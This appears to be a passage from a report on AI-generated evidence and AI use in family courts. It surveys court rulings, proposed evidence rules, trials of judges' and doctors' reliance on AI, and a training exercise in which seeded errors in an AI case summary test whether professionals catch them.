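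New York courts apply the *Frye* test of general acceptance. In *Matter of Weber*, Ranson, an expert witness, insisted that experts in his field generally accepted the use of AI tools such as Copilot to draft reports, but he could not name a publication that confirmed this. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on it.

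This decision has less authority than its fame suggests, because it comes from a trial-level court and the judge had already found Ranson unreliable for other reasons. For example, Ranson had calculated losses from 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008. The judge also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and treated its cautious replies as a sign that its developers saw a need for human checking, but a chatbot's answers about itself are weak evidence.

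Goldman argues in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that the court did not need a special rule for AI. Experts already have to explain their methods, so one who uses a spreadsheet should share it, and one who asks a chatbot for a valuation should share the questions. This seems right in principle, but a specific rule is still useful if experts don't realise that their ordinary duty covers a chatbot.

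If the judge admits the report, the lawyer can still argue that it deserves little weight. In a custody case, excluding the whole report may leave the judge without the only independent account of how the children are doing. If AI affected only one section, the judge could disregard that section, order a corrected report or have the evaluator testify about it. Exclusion is easier to justify if nobody can separate the evaluator's opinion from the AI output, or if the evaluator concealed her use of AI.

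### New rules on AI evidence

The US federal courts have considered a rule, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, that would require AI output a party submits without an expert to meet the standards for expert testimony in Rule 702. The output would have to help the court, be based on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

The rule would not directly cover an evaluator who used AI and then testified, because Rule 702 already applies to her. It better fits a case where a father submits a chatbot's analysis of the mother's messages with no expert to explain it. Federal rules don't bind state courts, although states can copy them.

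Supporters want to close a loophole that currently lets a party avoid the reliability test for experts by submitting a machine's output directly, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains. Some litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

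The US Department of Justice opposed the rule, arguing that existing rules are enough. The American Association for Justice thought it could make routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage harder to admit. Others objected to the cost of technical experts, which would favour the richer side. This matters in family courts, where many parents can't afford a lawyer, let alone a software expert. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that suppliers may also refuse to reveal their error rates and training data.

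The advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment. In May 2026, after receiving more than 70 written comments, it declined to advance the rule, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reports that the committee first wanted to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and hold a symposium. Baker Botts reports that panellists at the committee's October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

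In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project. They had not formally abandoned it, but American lawyers will have to rely on existing rules for now.

Ontario is closer to adopting specific rules for civil cases. Under its proposals, which still need the attorney general's approval, lawyers may have to disclose the AI system, how developers trained it, and the inputs and prompts. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that judges would not force anyone to reveal prompts, which may be confidential, but could refuse to admit the evidence without them. Judges would presume undisclosed AI evidence inadmissible unless its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect.

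The Supreme Court of New South Wales is stricter. Its practice note on generative AI requires experts to get the court's permission before using the technology to draft any part of a report. This lets the judge set conditions, such as keeping the prompts, before the expert starts work. But most Australian parenting disputes go to a federal court, where the practice note does not apply.

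## What trials of training and working rules have found

By the time a lawyer questions an evaluator in court, the evaluator has already relied on the AI output. Courts and professional bodies can try to prevent mistakes earlier, by training people or setting rules for how they use AI tools. The largest trial of training involved judges, but it did not measure undue deference. Most experiments that measured it involved doctors, students or online volunteers, so their results may not carry over to custody work.

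### The JudgeGPT trial

Mehmood and colleagues recruited 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total, and randomly assigned them to three groups. All three groups took a course, but only two could use JudgeGPT.

| Group | Judges | Course | Logins per judge by week 40 | Prompts per judge by week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | Nearly 60 | More than 200 |
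| JudgeGPT with a general course | 180 | Technology and law | About 20 | Fewer than 50 |
| General course only | 182 | Technology and law | No access | No access |

The targeted course had six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, on Zoom in the evenings after court. The judges also did five home assignments that required AI, and a final project. They practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and had to check each answer against the source material. The teachers showed them helpful and faulty responses, recommended JudgeGPT for improving and summarising text, and warned that it was most likely to hallucinate on general legal questions not tied to a particular statute or case.

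The general course also had six lectures, assignments and a project. It covered legal research, search tools, machine learning and the limits and biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT. The trial therefore compares two kinds of training and can't show how judges would have behaved with the tool but no training.

Judges who completed a course earned a certificate from ETH Zurich and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, and the most engaged 1% could win a trip to a symposium in Zurich. More than 95% of the judges submitted at least one assignment. A bar association that offers the same lectures without these incentives may get less effort.

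Forty weeks after getting access, judges who received targeted training had sent JudgeGPT roughly four times as many prompts as those who took the general course. Some of these prompts were homework, but the gap kept widening after the course ended.

The results for judges' self-reported use of AI in general are less clear. In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI at work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training raised this share by about 13 percentage points. However, most of the targeted group had trained in 2024, while the other two groups did not start until February 2025. When Mehmood and colleagues included only the targeted judges who had trained at the same time as the others, the increase was about 8 points. The increase for judges with JudgeGPT and the general course was about 7 points. Neither increase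 was statistically significant.

The trial's design changed while it was under way. According to its May 2024 registration, Mehmood and colleagues randomised the judges a second time after 205 more had asked to join. At that stage, they planned to compare judges who took the course early with those who took it later. They later added the group that received JudgeGPT and a general course, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of targeted training.

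The number of people who logged in to JudgeGPT at least once in a month also fell, from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts. Some judges may have switched to newer commercial products, which the researchers' logs would not record. A course that mainly explains one product's menus can go out of date within two years, but the habit of opening the source is useful with any tool.

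The researchers used a language model to sort the judges' conversations by task. For the average judge, about 40% were open legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff has to appear in person to file a family suit. Improving the judge's own text made up 17%, writing new text 15%, finding legal sources 12%, help with the decision 8% and summarising 4%. Compared with the general course, targeted training increased the shares for improving text and summarising and reduced the share for open legal questions.

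Using AI to improve a judge's own text is usually safer than asking it an open legal question, because the judge knows what she meant and can compare the two versions. To check an answer to a legal question, she has to do the research she hoped to avoid. Summarising is less clearly safe, because a judge who hasn't read the document can't tell what the summary left out. For a custody judge, a shift towards summaries of unread files could be a change for the worse.

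The same software classified how much of the work judges handed over. In about 18% of the average judge's conversations, the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose an outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. Targeted training seems to have increased the share of conversations in which the judge had already decided and wanted help only with the wording. But the software processed only the prompts, so if a judge had made up her mind and didn't type her conclusion, it would count her as handing over the decision. Judges asked for criticism of their own drafts or reasoning in fewer than 4% of conversations.

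### What the court records can show

The trial's best-known result is that targeted training with JudgeGPT was associated with 6.3% more resolved cases. This result comes from comparing the records of 118 districts, not individual judges. Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of each district's working judges who trained in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases in 2024 than their earlier records would predict.

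They estimated that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if its share went from zero to 100%. In the median district the share was about 20%, and the average district resolved 29,201 cases a year, so:

- 0.20 × 9,239 = about 1,848 more cases
- 1,848 ÷ 29,201 = about 6.3%

This result can't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool, because the judges who trained in March 2024 received both. The group due to receive JudgeGPT and a general course had not started when the court records ended. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that the gains may depend on targeted training, but their evidence comes from how judges used JudgeGPT, not from the court records.

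The effect is also surprisingly large. It implies that each trained judge resolved about 38 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. From March to August 2024, when the first group had almost all the JudgeGPT accounts, the average account had about ten conversations a month. To explain the effect, each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra resolved cases. An effect this large is possible if judges reused one template for many short orders, or if the course changed how they worked without JudgeGPT, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

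The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share can't be higher than 1. This may just be an error in the table. If the same numbers went into the analysis, a few extreme districts could strongly influence the estimate. However, the result stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time.

If judges were resolving cases faster by making worse decisions, more parties might appeal. The appeal rate fell by less than 1% in the median district, and the evidence for any fall is weak. These were appeals within the district courts, and rulings from the higher courts will take years. Appeals are also a poor measure of AI errors, because someone has to notice the error and be able to afford to challenge it.

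**Writing quality.** GPT-5-mini compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, one written before the course and one after, without being told which came first. It picked the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. The difference was only marginally significant. Two Pakistani lawyers who read 90 of the pairs made the same choice as GPT-5-mini about 71% of the time and the same choice as each other 73% of the time, excluding ties.

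This analysis covered only 259 judges, who had submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course. AI graders tend to favour AI-written text, and the later opinions of judges with targeted training contained about 8.5 percentage points more of it, over a base of 15%, so the higher ratings may partly reflect polish. The researchers also counted the statutes and precedents in each opinion but did not check whether the cases existed, so an invented case would have counted as one more legal argument.

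The paper and its appendices don't report how many AI mistakes the judges caught, and the registered plan didn't include that measure. Mehmood and colleagues listed participation, tool use, the quality of judgments, and judges' opinions of AI as main outcomes, and backlog and workload as secondary ones. The trial shows that targeted training shifted which tasks judges gave to the AI, mostly towards safer ones, but it doesn't show that judges became less likely to accept a wrong answer.

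More use can lead to more accepted errors. Suppose 5% of JudgeGPT's answers are wrong. A judge with the general course who sends 50 prompts gets 2.5 wrong answers on average, and if she accepts half of them, she accepts 1.25. A judge with targeted training who sends 200 prompts gets ten wrong answers on average, so she would have to accept no more than one in eight to match her colleague's total. The trial doesn't show whether the training made judges that careful.

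### AI-trained doctors who received wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues measured what happens when trained people get bad advice, in a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan. The trial ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had first completed a 20-hour course. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

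NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors then worked through six fictitious patient cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Twenty hours of training didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, even though they were free to ignore the tool. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

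The gap between the groups also can't be attributed to undue deference alone. Error-free suggestions from ChatGPT may have helped one group of doctors score higher, so the other group missed that help as well as being exposed to errors. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

Professional experience doesn't fully protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

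| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. An evaluator who has written hundreds of custody reports may also be better than a novice at rejecting a wrong AI recommendation, but her experience doesn't replace checking it. Her first few weeks with a good tool could lead her to trust it too much, as the ten correct suggestions may have done for the radiologists, though Dratsch and colleagues didn't test radiologists without them.

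### Training with examples of failure

Letting people experience a machine's failure may work better than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Twenty-four participants ran a process-control simulation in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. During training, one group saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses, while the other was only told that it might.

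The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before acting on a diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail checked more, but many still didn't check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked the least. The study supports using seeded errors (mistakes planted in an AI output to test whether a trainee finds them) to encourage checking. With only 24 people, it is much weaker evidence that checking more prevents wrong decisions.

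A warning can still help with some errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained people to recognise automation bias before a simulated flight task. The training reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed, but not the number of events they missed when the automated system failed to flag them. Working in pairs did not help with either kind of error.

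A custody evaluator who has learned about automation bias may look twice at an entry that seems wrong in an AI-generated chronology, but knowing about the bias gives her no reason to think of a police report that the chronology left out. A second reader who starts from the same chronology may miss the report too. The evaluator probably needs a separate procedure for omissions, such as checking the chronology against a list of expected documents.

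Training may also work better when it covers the specific tool people will use. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, gave online participants different tutorials before they worked with a prediction model. An interactive tutorial about that specific model led participants who were good at the task to rely less on the model where they could outperform it. None of the tutorials changed how much participants who were poor at the task relied on the model.

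If this holds for lawyers, a course on AI won't make up for weak knowledge of relocation law, because a lawyer who doesn't know the law has little to check a wrong memo against.

### Training people to use what the machine doesn't know

Most of these experiments used tasks with a right answer. In child protection there often isn't one, or it becomes clear only years later. In *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues therefore taught people to weigh an AI prediction against information that they have and the model lacks, a skill the researchers call critical use.

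In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of possible child maltreatment with the help of a risk score. They could also read a written account of each family, which the model that produced the score had not used. With practice, they came to disagree with the score in patterns similar to those of experienced child welfare workers. Their explanations showed that they used the written accounts to decide when to rely on the score.

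This experiment is probably the closest match to custody evaluation among the training experiments, because an evaluator also has to combine a machine's output with what she has seen and heard. But participants who resembled experienced workers weren't necessarily right, because those workers have biases and blind spots too. The participants were also novices taking part online, so the experiment doesn't show how professionals working with real families would respond.

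### Trials with law students

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned lawyers, law students or custody evaluators to training and then counted how many AI errors they caught. In the debt-case trial, every student received the same training, so the results don't show what effect the training had.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to counting errors, but it compared tools rather than training. It assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive on most tasks. Work done with o1-preview contained more hallucinations than work done without AI, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many. A law firm's choice of tool may therefore affect the number of false citations as much as training does, though both products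 have since changed.

### Recording one's own view first

Working rules change the order or conditions of the work, so they don't require people to become better at spotting errors. Under one common rule, people write down their own answer before they see the AI's.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to choose ingredient substitutions that would make meals healthier, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide alone first and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others had to click to see it. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

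The designs reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, and the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking than to others. If a court lets its judges choose the interface they find most pleasant, they may choose the one that leads them to defer most to the AI.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) found a drawback to having professionals record an answer before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

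The rule can therefore replace some over-reliance on AI with under-reliance. It also falls far short of preventing over-reliance. The physicians in the citation trial recorded their own answers first and still gave up about one in three correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

In custody work, the rule makes most sense for questions on which the evaluator was appointed to give an independent opinion, such as which parent can better support the child's schooling. It makes less sense for dates and page references, which she can settle by opening the source. The rule can't help a judge who hasn't read the file, because she has no view to record.

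### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they know they will have to justify their work. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to explain their performance in a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have this benefit.

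Judges and lawyers are already responsible for what they sign, but a general responsibility that rarely leads to questions may not make them as careful as knowing that someone will ask about a particular piece of work. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of many experiments, that accountability encourages careful thinking only under certain conditions. Before they form an opinion, people need to know that they will have to justify it, and they shouldn't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed and interested in accuracy, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

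A court could meet most of these conditions by telling judges in advance that a colleague will check a random sample of AI-assisted orders against the file. Evaluating judges by the number of cases they close would have the opposite effect. If a court uses the JudgeGPT result to set higher targets, its judges become accountable for speed and start to see checking an AI summary as a delay.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

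An AI tool can point to the relevant evidence and leave the conclusion to the reader. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this with nutrition decisions in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* People made better choices when the AI gave a recommendation with an explanation, but they didn't learn anything from it, even if they had made their own choice first. When the AI gave only the explanation and people had to reach their own decision, they made better choices and also learned.

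Evidence from the legal field is consistent with this but limited. It comes mainly from the earlier experiment in which highlighted text helped law students more than AI summaries did.

A tool for evaluators could list every message about money or phones, with dates and links, without stating whether they amount to coercive control. The evaluator would have to read the messages and form an opinion, with no verdict to defer to, but the software would still choose which messages to show her. If it found only the mother's angry replies, the evaluator might reach an unfair conclusion and believe it was entirely her own.

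### Time

All these rules depend on people having time to follow them. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that online participants were less likely to stay with an AI's wrong prediction when they had more time to decide. The researchers also proposed giving people extra time on cases where the AI is least confident. This would use time efficiently but would fail with a model that is highly confident in its wrong answers.

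Court staff in Los Angeles have four minutes to check each default judgment file against more than a dozen legal requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each requirement. If writing down a provisional answer for each one took five seconds, it would use at least a quarter of the four minutes.

AI can free some time for checking. If court staff saved the same proportion of their time as the law students who used the debt-case assistant, they would gain about a minute per file, enough to open one or two sources. But they will have no more time to question the tool's output if managers use the time saved to assign more files.

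Custody judges have more time for each case, but the files are longer too. A court that wants its judges to verify AI chronologies should therefore estimate how long this takes and subtract it from the time it expects to save. Mehmood and colleagues estimated that JudgeGPT saved about $38 for every dollar spent on running it, but they didn't count the nine hours of lectures each judge attended or labour costs such as development and support.

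### Does human oversight legitimise poor tools?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules like these may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. He points to research suggesting that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as notice an algorithm's mistakes and know when to override it. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, who then takes the blame for a tool she didn't choose and can't repair.

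Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review this justification before the agency may use the tool. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the human.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that besides correcting errors, people may give reasons, treat those affected with dignity and take responsibility. A parent who loses time with a child may reasonably want a judge to hear her and explain the decision, even if the judge is no better than software at finding mistakes in the file. This is a good reason to keep judges, but it doesn't answer Green's point about faulty tools, since a judge can be respectful and still rely on a false summary.

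Others accept much of his diagnosis and try to improve oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposed that institutions should put checks on their overseers rather than simply trust them, for example by limiting their terms and having several people decide together. The flight simulation with pairs suggests that adding a second person isn't enough if both watch the same screen.

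A third reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people's ability to oversee these tools. Criminal judges often override risk scores, and the law students in the debt-case trial caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The students' result suggests that oversight can work under good conditions, which is compatible with Green's demand that an agency show that oversight works under the agency's own conditions.

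His test is useful for family courts because it puts the burden of proof on the institution that buys the tool. JudgeGPT would not yet pass it, because the researchers have evidence that trained judges used the tool more and for different tasks, but none on how often those judges noticed a wrong answer. To pass, a family court would have to collect that evidence from its own judges, using its own tool and in the time they normally have for a case.

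## Building a course and testing what people learned

As part of its training, a family court can test whether its judges notice when an AI's answer is wrong. Judicial colleges, bar associations and evaluators' professional bodies first have to decide what kind of course to run. Researchers have rarely compared the options directly, so the choice depends mostly on what each profession has to check and on experience from existing programmes.

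### One course for everyone, or one for each profession

Judges, lawyers and evaluators need some of the same knowledge, such as how a model generates text and how to trace a claim to its source. Teaching the groups this material together costs less, and each group learns how the others use AI output. But their tasks differ. A judge often has to decide whether to rely on someone else's summary, while an evaluator may have to correct a summary of her own.

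In the United States, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute run a free programme called AI Literacy for Courts. The State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly* describes more than 20 resources, including videos, webinars and short knowledge checks. Eight are for everyone, and the others are for particular roles, such as judges, staff attorneys, clerks and interpreters. Custody evaluators are not on the list, but one option for them is the November 2026 session of the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts.

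A custody course could teach the shared material in a morning and then give each profession its own task on the same invented case file. Using one file lets instructors compare what the three groups miss.

### General knowledge, or a particular tool

UNESCO and the University of Oxford launched a general course, AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law, in spring 2026. *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (Pingen, 2026) says it covers AI in legal research, evidence analysis, translation, case management and risk assessment. A general course suits a bar association whose members use many different products, and it stays useful when a supplier redesigns a menu. But a lawyer could finish it without learning whether her own research tool shows the passages it retrieved.

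New Jersey's courts built their own AI system and offer judges training in it, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). This lets judges practise on the system they will use at work. Similar training changed how judges used JudgeGPT, but nobody knows whether it made them better at catching errors.

Courts without their own system can practice in NCSC's *AI sandbox*, a ChatGPT-based tool in a protected cloud where users can upload documents, try different models and start from a library of example prompts. It is only for judges and court staff (NCSC, *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff*, 2025), so private lawyers and many evaluators would need something else. The example prompts mainly teach people to get useful output, so a trainer would have to add documents with known mistakes to teach them to check it.

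The best course would probably teach checks that work with any tool, such as opening the source, and then have people practise them in the product they use.

### Live or self-paced teaching

The UNESCO-Oxford course is self-paced, takes about 18 hours and ends with a certificate, according to CCJ Academy's *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (2026). Exeter College (2026) reports that it is free for up to 100,000 judges and judicial professionals in 100 countries, far more than a live course could reach. The European Commission's *UNESCO Massive Open Online Course* lists another free UNESCO online course on AI and the rule of law, available in seven languages. But nobody watches online learners check a document or points out mistakes such as stopping one line too early.

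The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has trained Ukrainian judges in several formats. In a course on AI and human rights that began in March 2026, two national tutors worked with a group of judges and prosecutors for three months, and anyone can take the same course alone online (Council of Europe, 2026). Earlier that month, other Ukrainian judges attended a two-day training in Yaremche. They learned about different AI models, European regulation, data protection and the problems of writing judgments with AI. They also did tasks modelled on situations at work, according to SUD.UA's *ИИ и администрирование правосудия* ("AI and the administration of justice").

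The *Model Technology Curriculum for Judges* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), recommends mixing online and face-to-face teaching. Ideally, judges with experience of the technology would teach alongside computer scientists. Some judges avoid new software because they are afraid of breaking something, so CEPEJ wants them to practise where mistakes have no consequences.

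CEPEJ also describes an exercise from a February 2026 seminar in Paris. The organisers asked several AI systems to apply child maintenance law to an invented family living in two countries. Judges discussed the same case and then compared the results. An exercise like this shows people where their answers differ from the AI's, but it can't show which answers are wrong unless the organisers know the right one.

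### Voluntary or compulsory attendance

People who take a course voluntarily are usually interested in it, and they may ask franker questions among colleagues. Three American judges founded the Judicial AI Consortium in January 2026 for judges only. It holds an open forum roughly every quarter, according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, and Law360 put its membership at about 350 in June. But a judge who accepts AI summaries without checking them may see no reason to sign up for voluntary training.

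Compulsory training reaches that judge too, but it takes time away from cases, and she may sit through it without paying attention. Compulsory training is still rare. Law360 reports that the NCSC knew of no state court system that required judges to train in AI, though four county courts in California did (Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara).

In England and Wales, the Judicial College's prospectus for 2026 to 2027 lists no live course devoted to AI and mentions AI only in a seminar for employment judges on AI in the workplace (Judicial College, 2026). Some teaching is evidently happening elsewhere. *UK Judges Being Trained To Spot AI Threats In Courtrooms* (Faulkner, 2026) reports that the head of the judiciary said in March that judges were learning to recognise the use of AI in court. The Judicial College (2026) has also promised training in the responsible use of AI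 in its strategy for 2026 to 2030.

### Kayden's Law as a model for a mandate

Kayden's Law, which the US Congress passed in 2022, provides a model of compulsory training for custody professionals in another subject. It offers states extra grant money if they adopt certain rules for custody cases. One rule requires judges, custody evaluators, mediators, children's lawyers and other court personnel to complete at least 20 hours of training on domestic violence and child abuse, then at least 15 more every five years.

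The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 34—Crime Control and Law Enforcement* also regulates the teaching. The subjects include coercive control and bias, and the content must rely on peer-reviewed research. The teacher must have substantial experience helping survivors and, if possible, teach the course with a survivor.

An AI mandate could copy several of these features, especially covering evaluators as well as judges and requiring teachers with practical experience. It should probably also cover parents' lawyers, whom Kayden's Law does not list. The larger gap is that the law requires 20 hours of training but no test, so someone can comply without learning anything.

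BWJP's *The 2022 Reauthorization of the Violence Against Women Act* (2023), by an American organisation that works on domestic violence, raises other problems:

- **Money.** Congress had not yet provided the funding when BWJP wrote. Even with full funding, the average state would have gained only about $275,000 a year for up to four years.
- **Judicial independence.** BWJP addresses states whose constitutions prohibit compulsory training for judges, and thinks they would probably not qualify for the money.
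- **Outdated content.** The law requires teaching about the "cycle of violence", a concept that BWJP considers outdated and unsupported by research.

A Colorado General Assembly bill summary shows one way to handle judges separately. The bill applied the 20- and 15-hour training requirements to evaluators and other court personnel, but only required a task force to study the requirements for judges.

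Outdated content would be a worse problem in AI training. A statute that listed today's typical errors could be wrong within a year or two. A safer approach is to put the purpose and the test in the rule and let the training body update the syllabus.

According to NCJFCJ (2026), a body for American family court judges, one state requires 20 hours of training within a judge's first year of hearing custody cases that involve abuse. For AI training, it would be better to require the first session before a judge uses a tool on a real case.

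### One session, or refreshers

A single session is easier to organise and may be enough for the basics, but AI tools change faster than most training cycles. The Judicial College requires judges to retrain every three years if they hear certain serious cases, such as those in which the state intervenes to protect a child. Under the five-year cycle in Kayden's Law, a judge who trained in early 2022 would not have to retrain until 2027, more than four years after the release of ChatGPT.

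Trainers could instead run short refreshers when a new model or search function is introduced, or after several users miss the same mistake. A half-hour session on one recent error takes little time away from cases.

### An exercise with seeded errors

CEPEJ's curriculum includes scenarios about AI mistakes. In one, an AI draft cites three cases, two of which don't exist. In another, a judge short of time accepts a draft that contains a factual error. Participants discuss what the judge should do about a mistake already described in the scenario. In an exercise with seeded errors, they would have to find the mistake themselves.

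In this invented file, eight-year-old Ama lives with her mother, Efua. Her father, Daniel, wants equal time with her. The 60-page file contains two school reports, interview transcripts, messages, two court orders and a judgment. The AI summary has 26 numbered passages. Twenty are sound, and the trainer has put an error in each of the other six.

| Passage in the AI summary | What the file contains |
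|---|---|
| Ama's school attendance is good, at 96% | The figure comes from the autumn report. The summary leaves out the spring report, which gives 84% |
| Ama is confused about who her mother is | She calls her aunt "mother", as children in Efua's family do, and she correctly named Efua as her own mother |
| Ama said, "I feel safer at Dad's" | The sentence is not in any transcript |
| The parents argued about money | Efua says Daniel made her photograph every receipt, and 14 of his messages ask for photographs. Daniel says they had agreed a budget |
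| Ama spends every weekend with Daniel under the court's order | A later order changed this to alternate weekends |
| An appeal court held that equal time is the starting point | A dissenting judge wrote this, and the majority disagreed |

The last error is modeled on a real one. In *The prepared judge*, Butler (2026) reports from a webinar for American judges that AI tools can confuse a dissent with the majority's decision.

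The trainer should prepare the summary in advance so that everyone gets the same text. The file must contain the correct answer for each error, or the exercise will test guessing. Two experienced colleagues should check the answers independently, and the trainer should rewrite any "sound" passage they dispute. Someone who knows the family's culture should help write the passage about Ama's aunt.

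The passage about money plays down Efua's allegation. In a second version, the summary presents the allegation as established and leaves out Daniel's reply. The trainer gives each version to half of the group. Otherwise people might conclude that AI summaries always err against mothers, which would be another bias.

Everyone does the same task. They have an hour with the file and the summary. They accept or reject each passage and give a page number for each rejection. Before they see the answers, they estimate what share of the errors they found.

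Each judge writes the factual background for a judgment, using only passages she has accepted or corrected. She also lists the questions she would ask the parents about the receipts.

The lawyers treat the summary as if the other parent had filed it, and write a letter correcting it. Half represent Efua and half represent Daniel, so the trainer can see whether they mostly find the errors that hurt their own client. For example, the invented quotation helps Daniel, so his lawyers may be slower to question it.

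In the evaluators' task, each evaluator treats the summary as if her own tool had produced it. She corrects it, sets out both parents' accounts of the receipts with page references, and writes the questions she would ask Ama's aunt.

The three professions then debrief in mixed groups. For each error, someone who found it shows the others the page that reveals it, and the trainer asks those who missed it whether they had opened that page. A lawyer who never opened the judgment needs a better routine. One who mistook the dissent for the court's decision needs help with reading judgments, and more reminders to check sources wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

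The group should also go through the sound passages that people rejected. At the end, the trainer explains that she chose the number of errors herself, so the rate of six in 26 doesn't show how often a real tool is wrong.

People who know that a summary contains mistakes will probably look harder for them than they do at work. A more realistic test spreads several practice files over a few weeks and leaves some of the summaries free of errors. Participants should agree to this beforehand, and nobody should plant an error in a real case.

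### Scoring both kinds of mistake

For each person, the trainer needs the detection rate (the share of seeded errors the person caught) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound passages the person rejected). These are easier to collect than the two reliance rates because people don't have to answer before they see the AI output. But without those initial answers, the trainer can't tell who abandoned a correct answer after seeing the output.

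| Trainee | Errors caught, out of 6 | Sound passages rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Rejects everything | 6 (100%) | 20 (100%) |
| Suspicious reader | 5 (83%) | 9 (45%) |
| Careful reader | 5 (83%) | 2 (10%) |

If the trainer counted only the errors caught, the person who rejected everything would score highest without checking anything, and the suspicious and careful readers would get the same score. At work, the suspicious reader would waste hours on correct passages and might leave true facts out of a judgment.

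Page numbers help distinguish trainees who checked from those who guessed correctly. A trainee who rejects the attendance figure because it "seems high" should get no credit unless she also finds the spring report.

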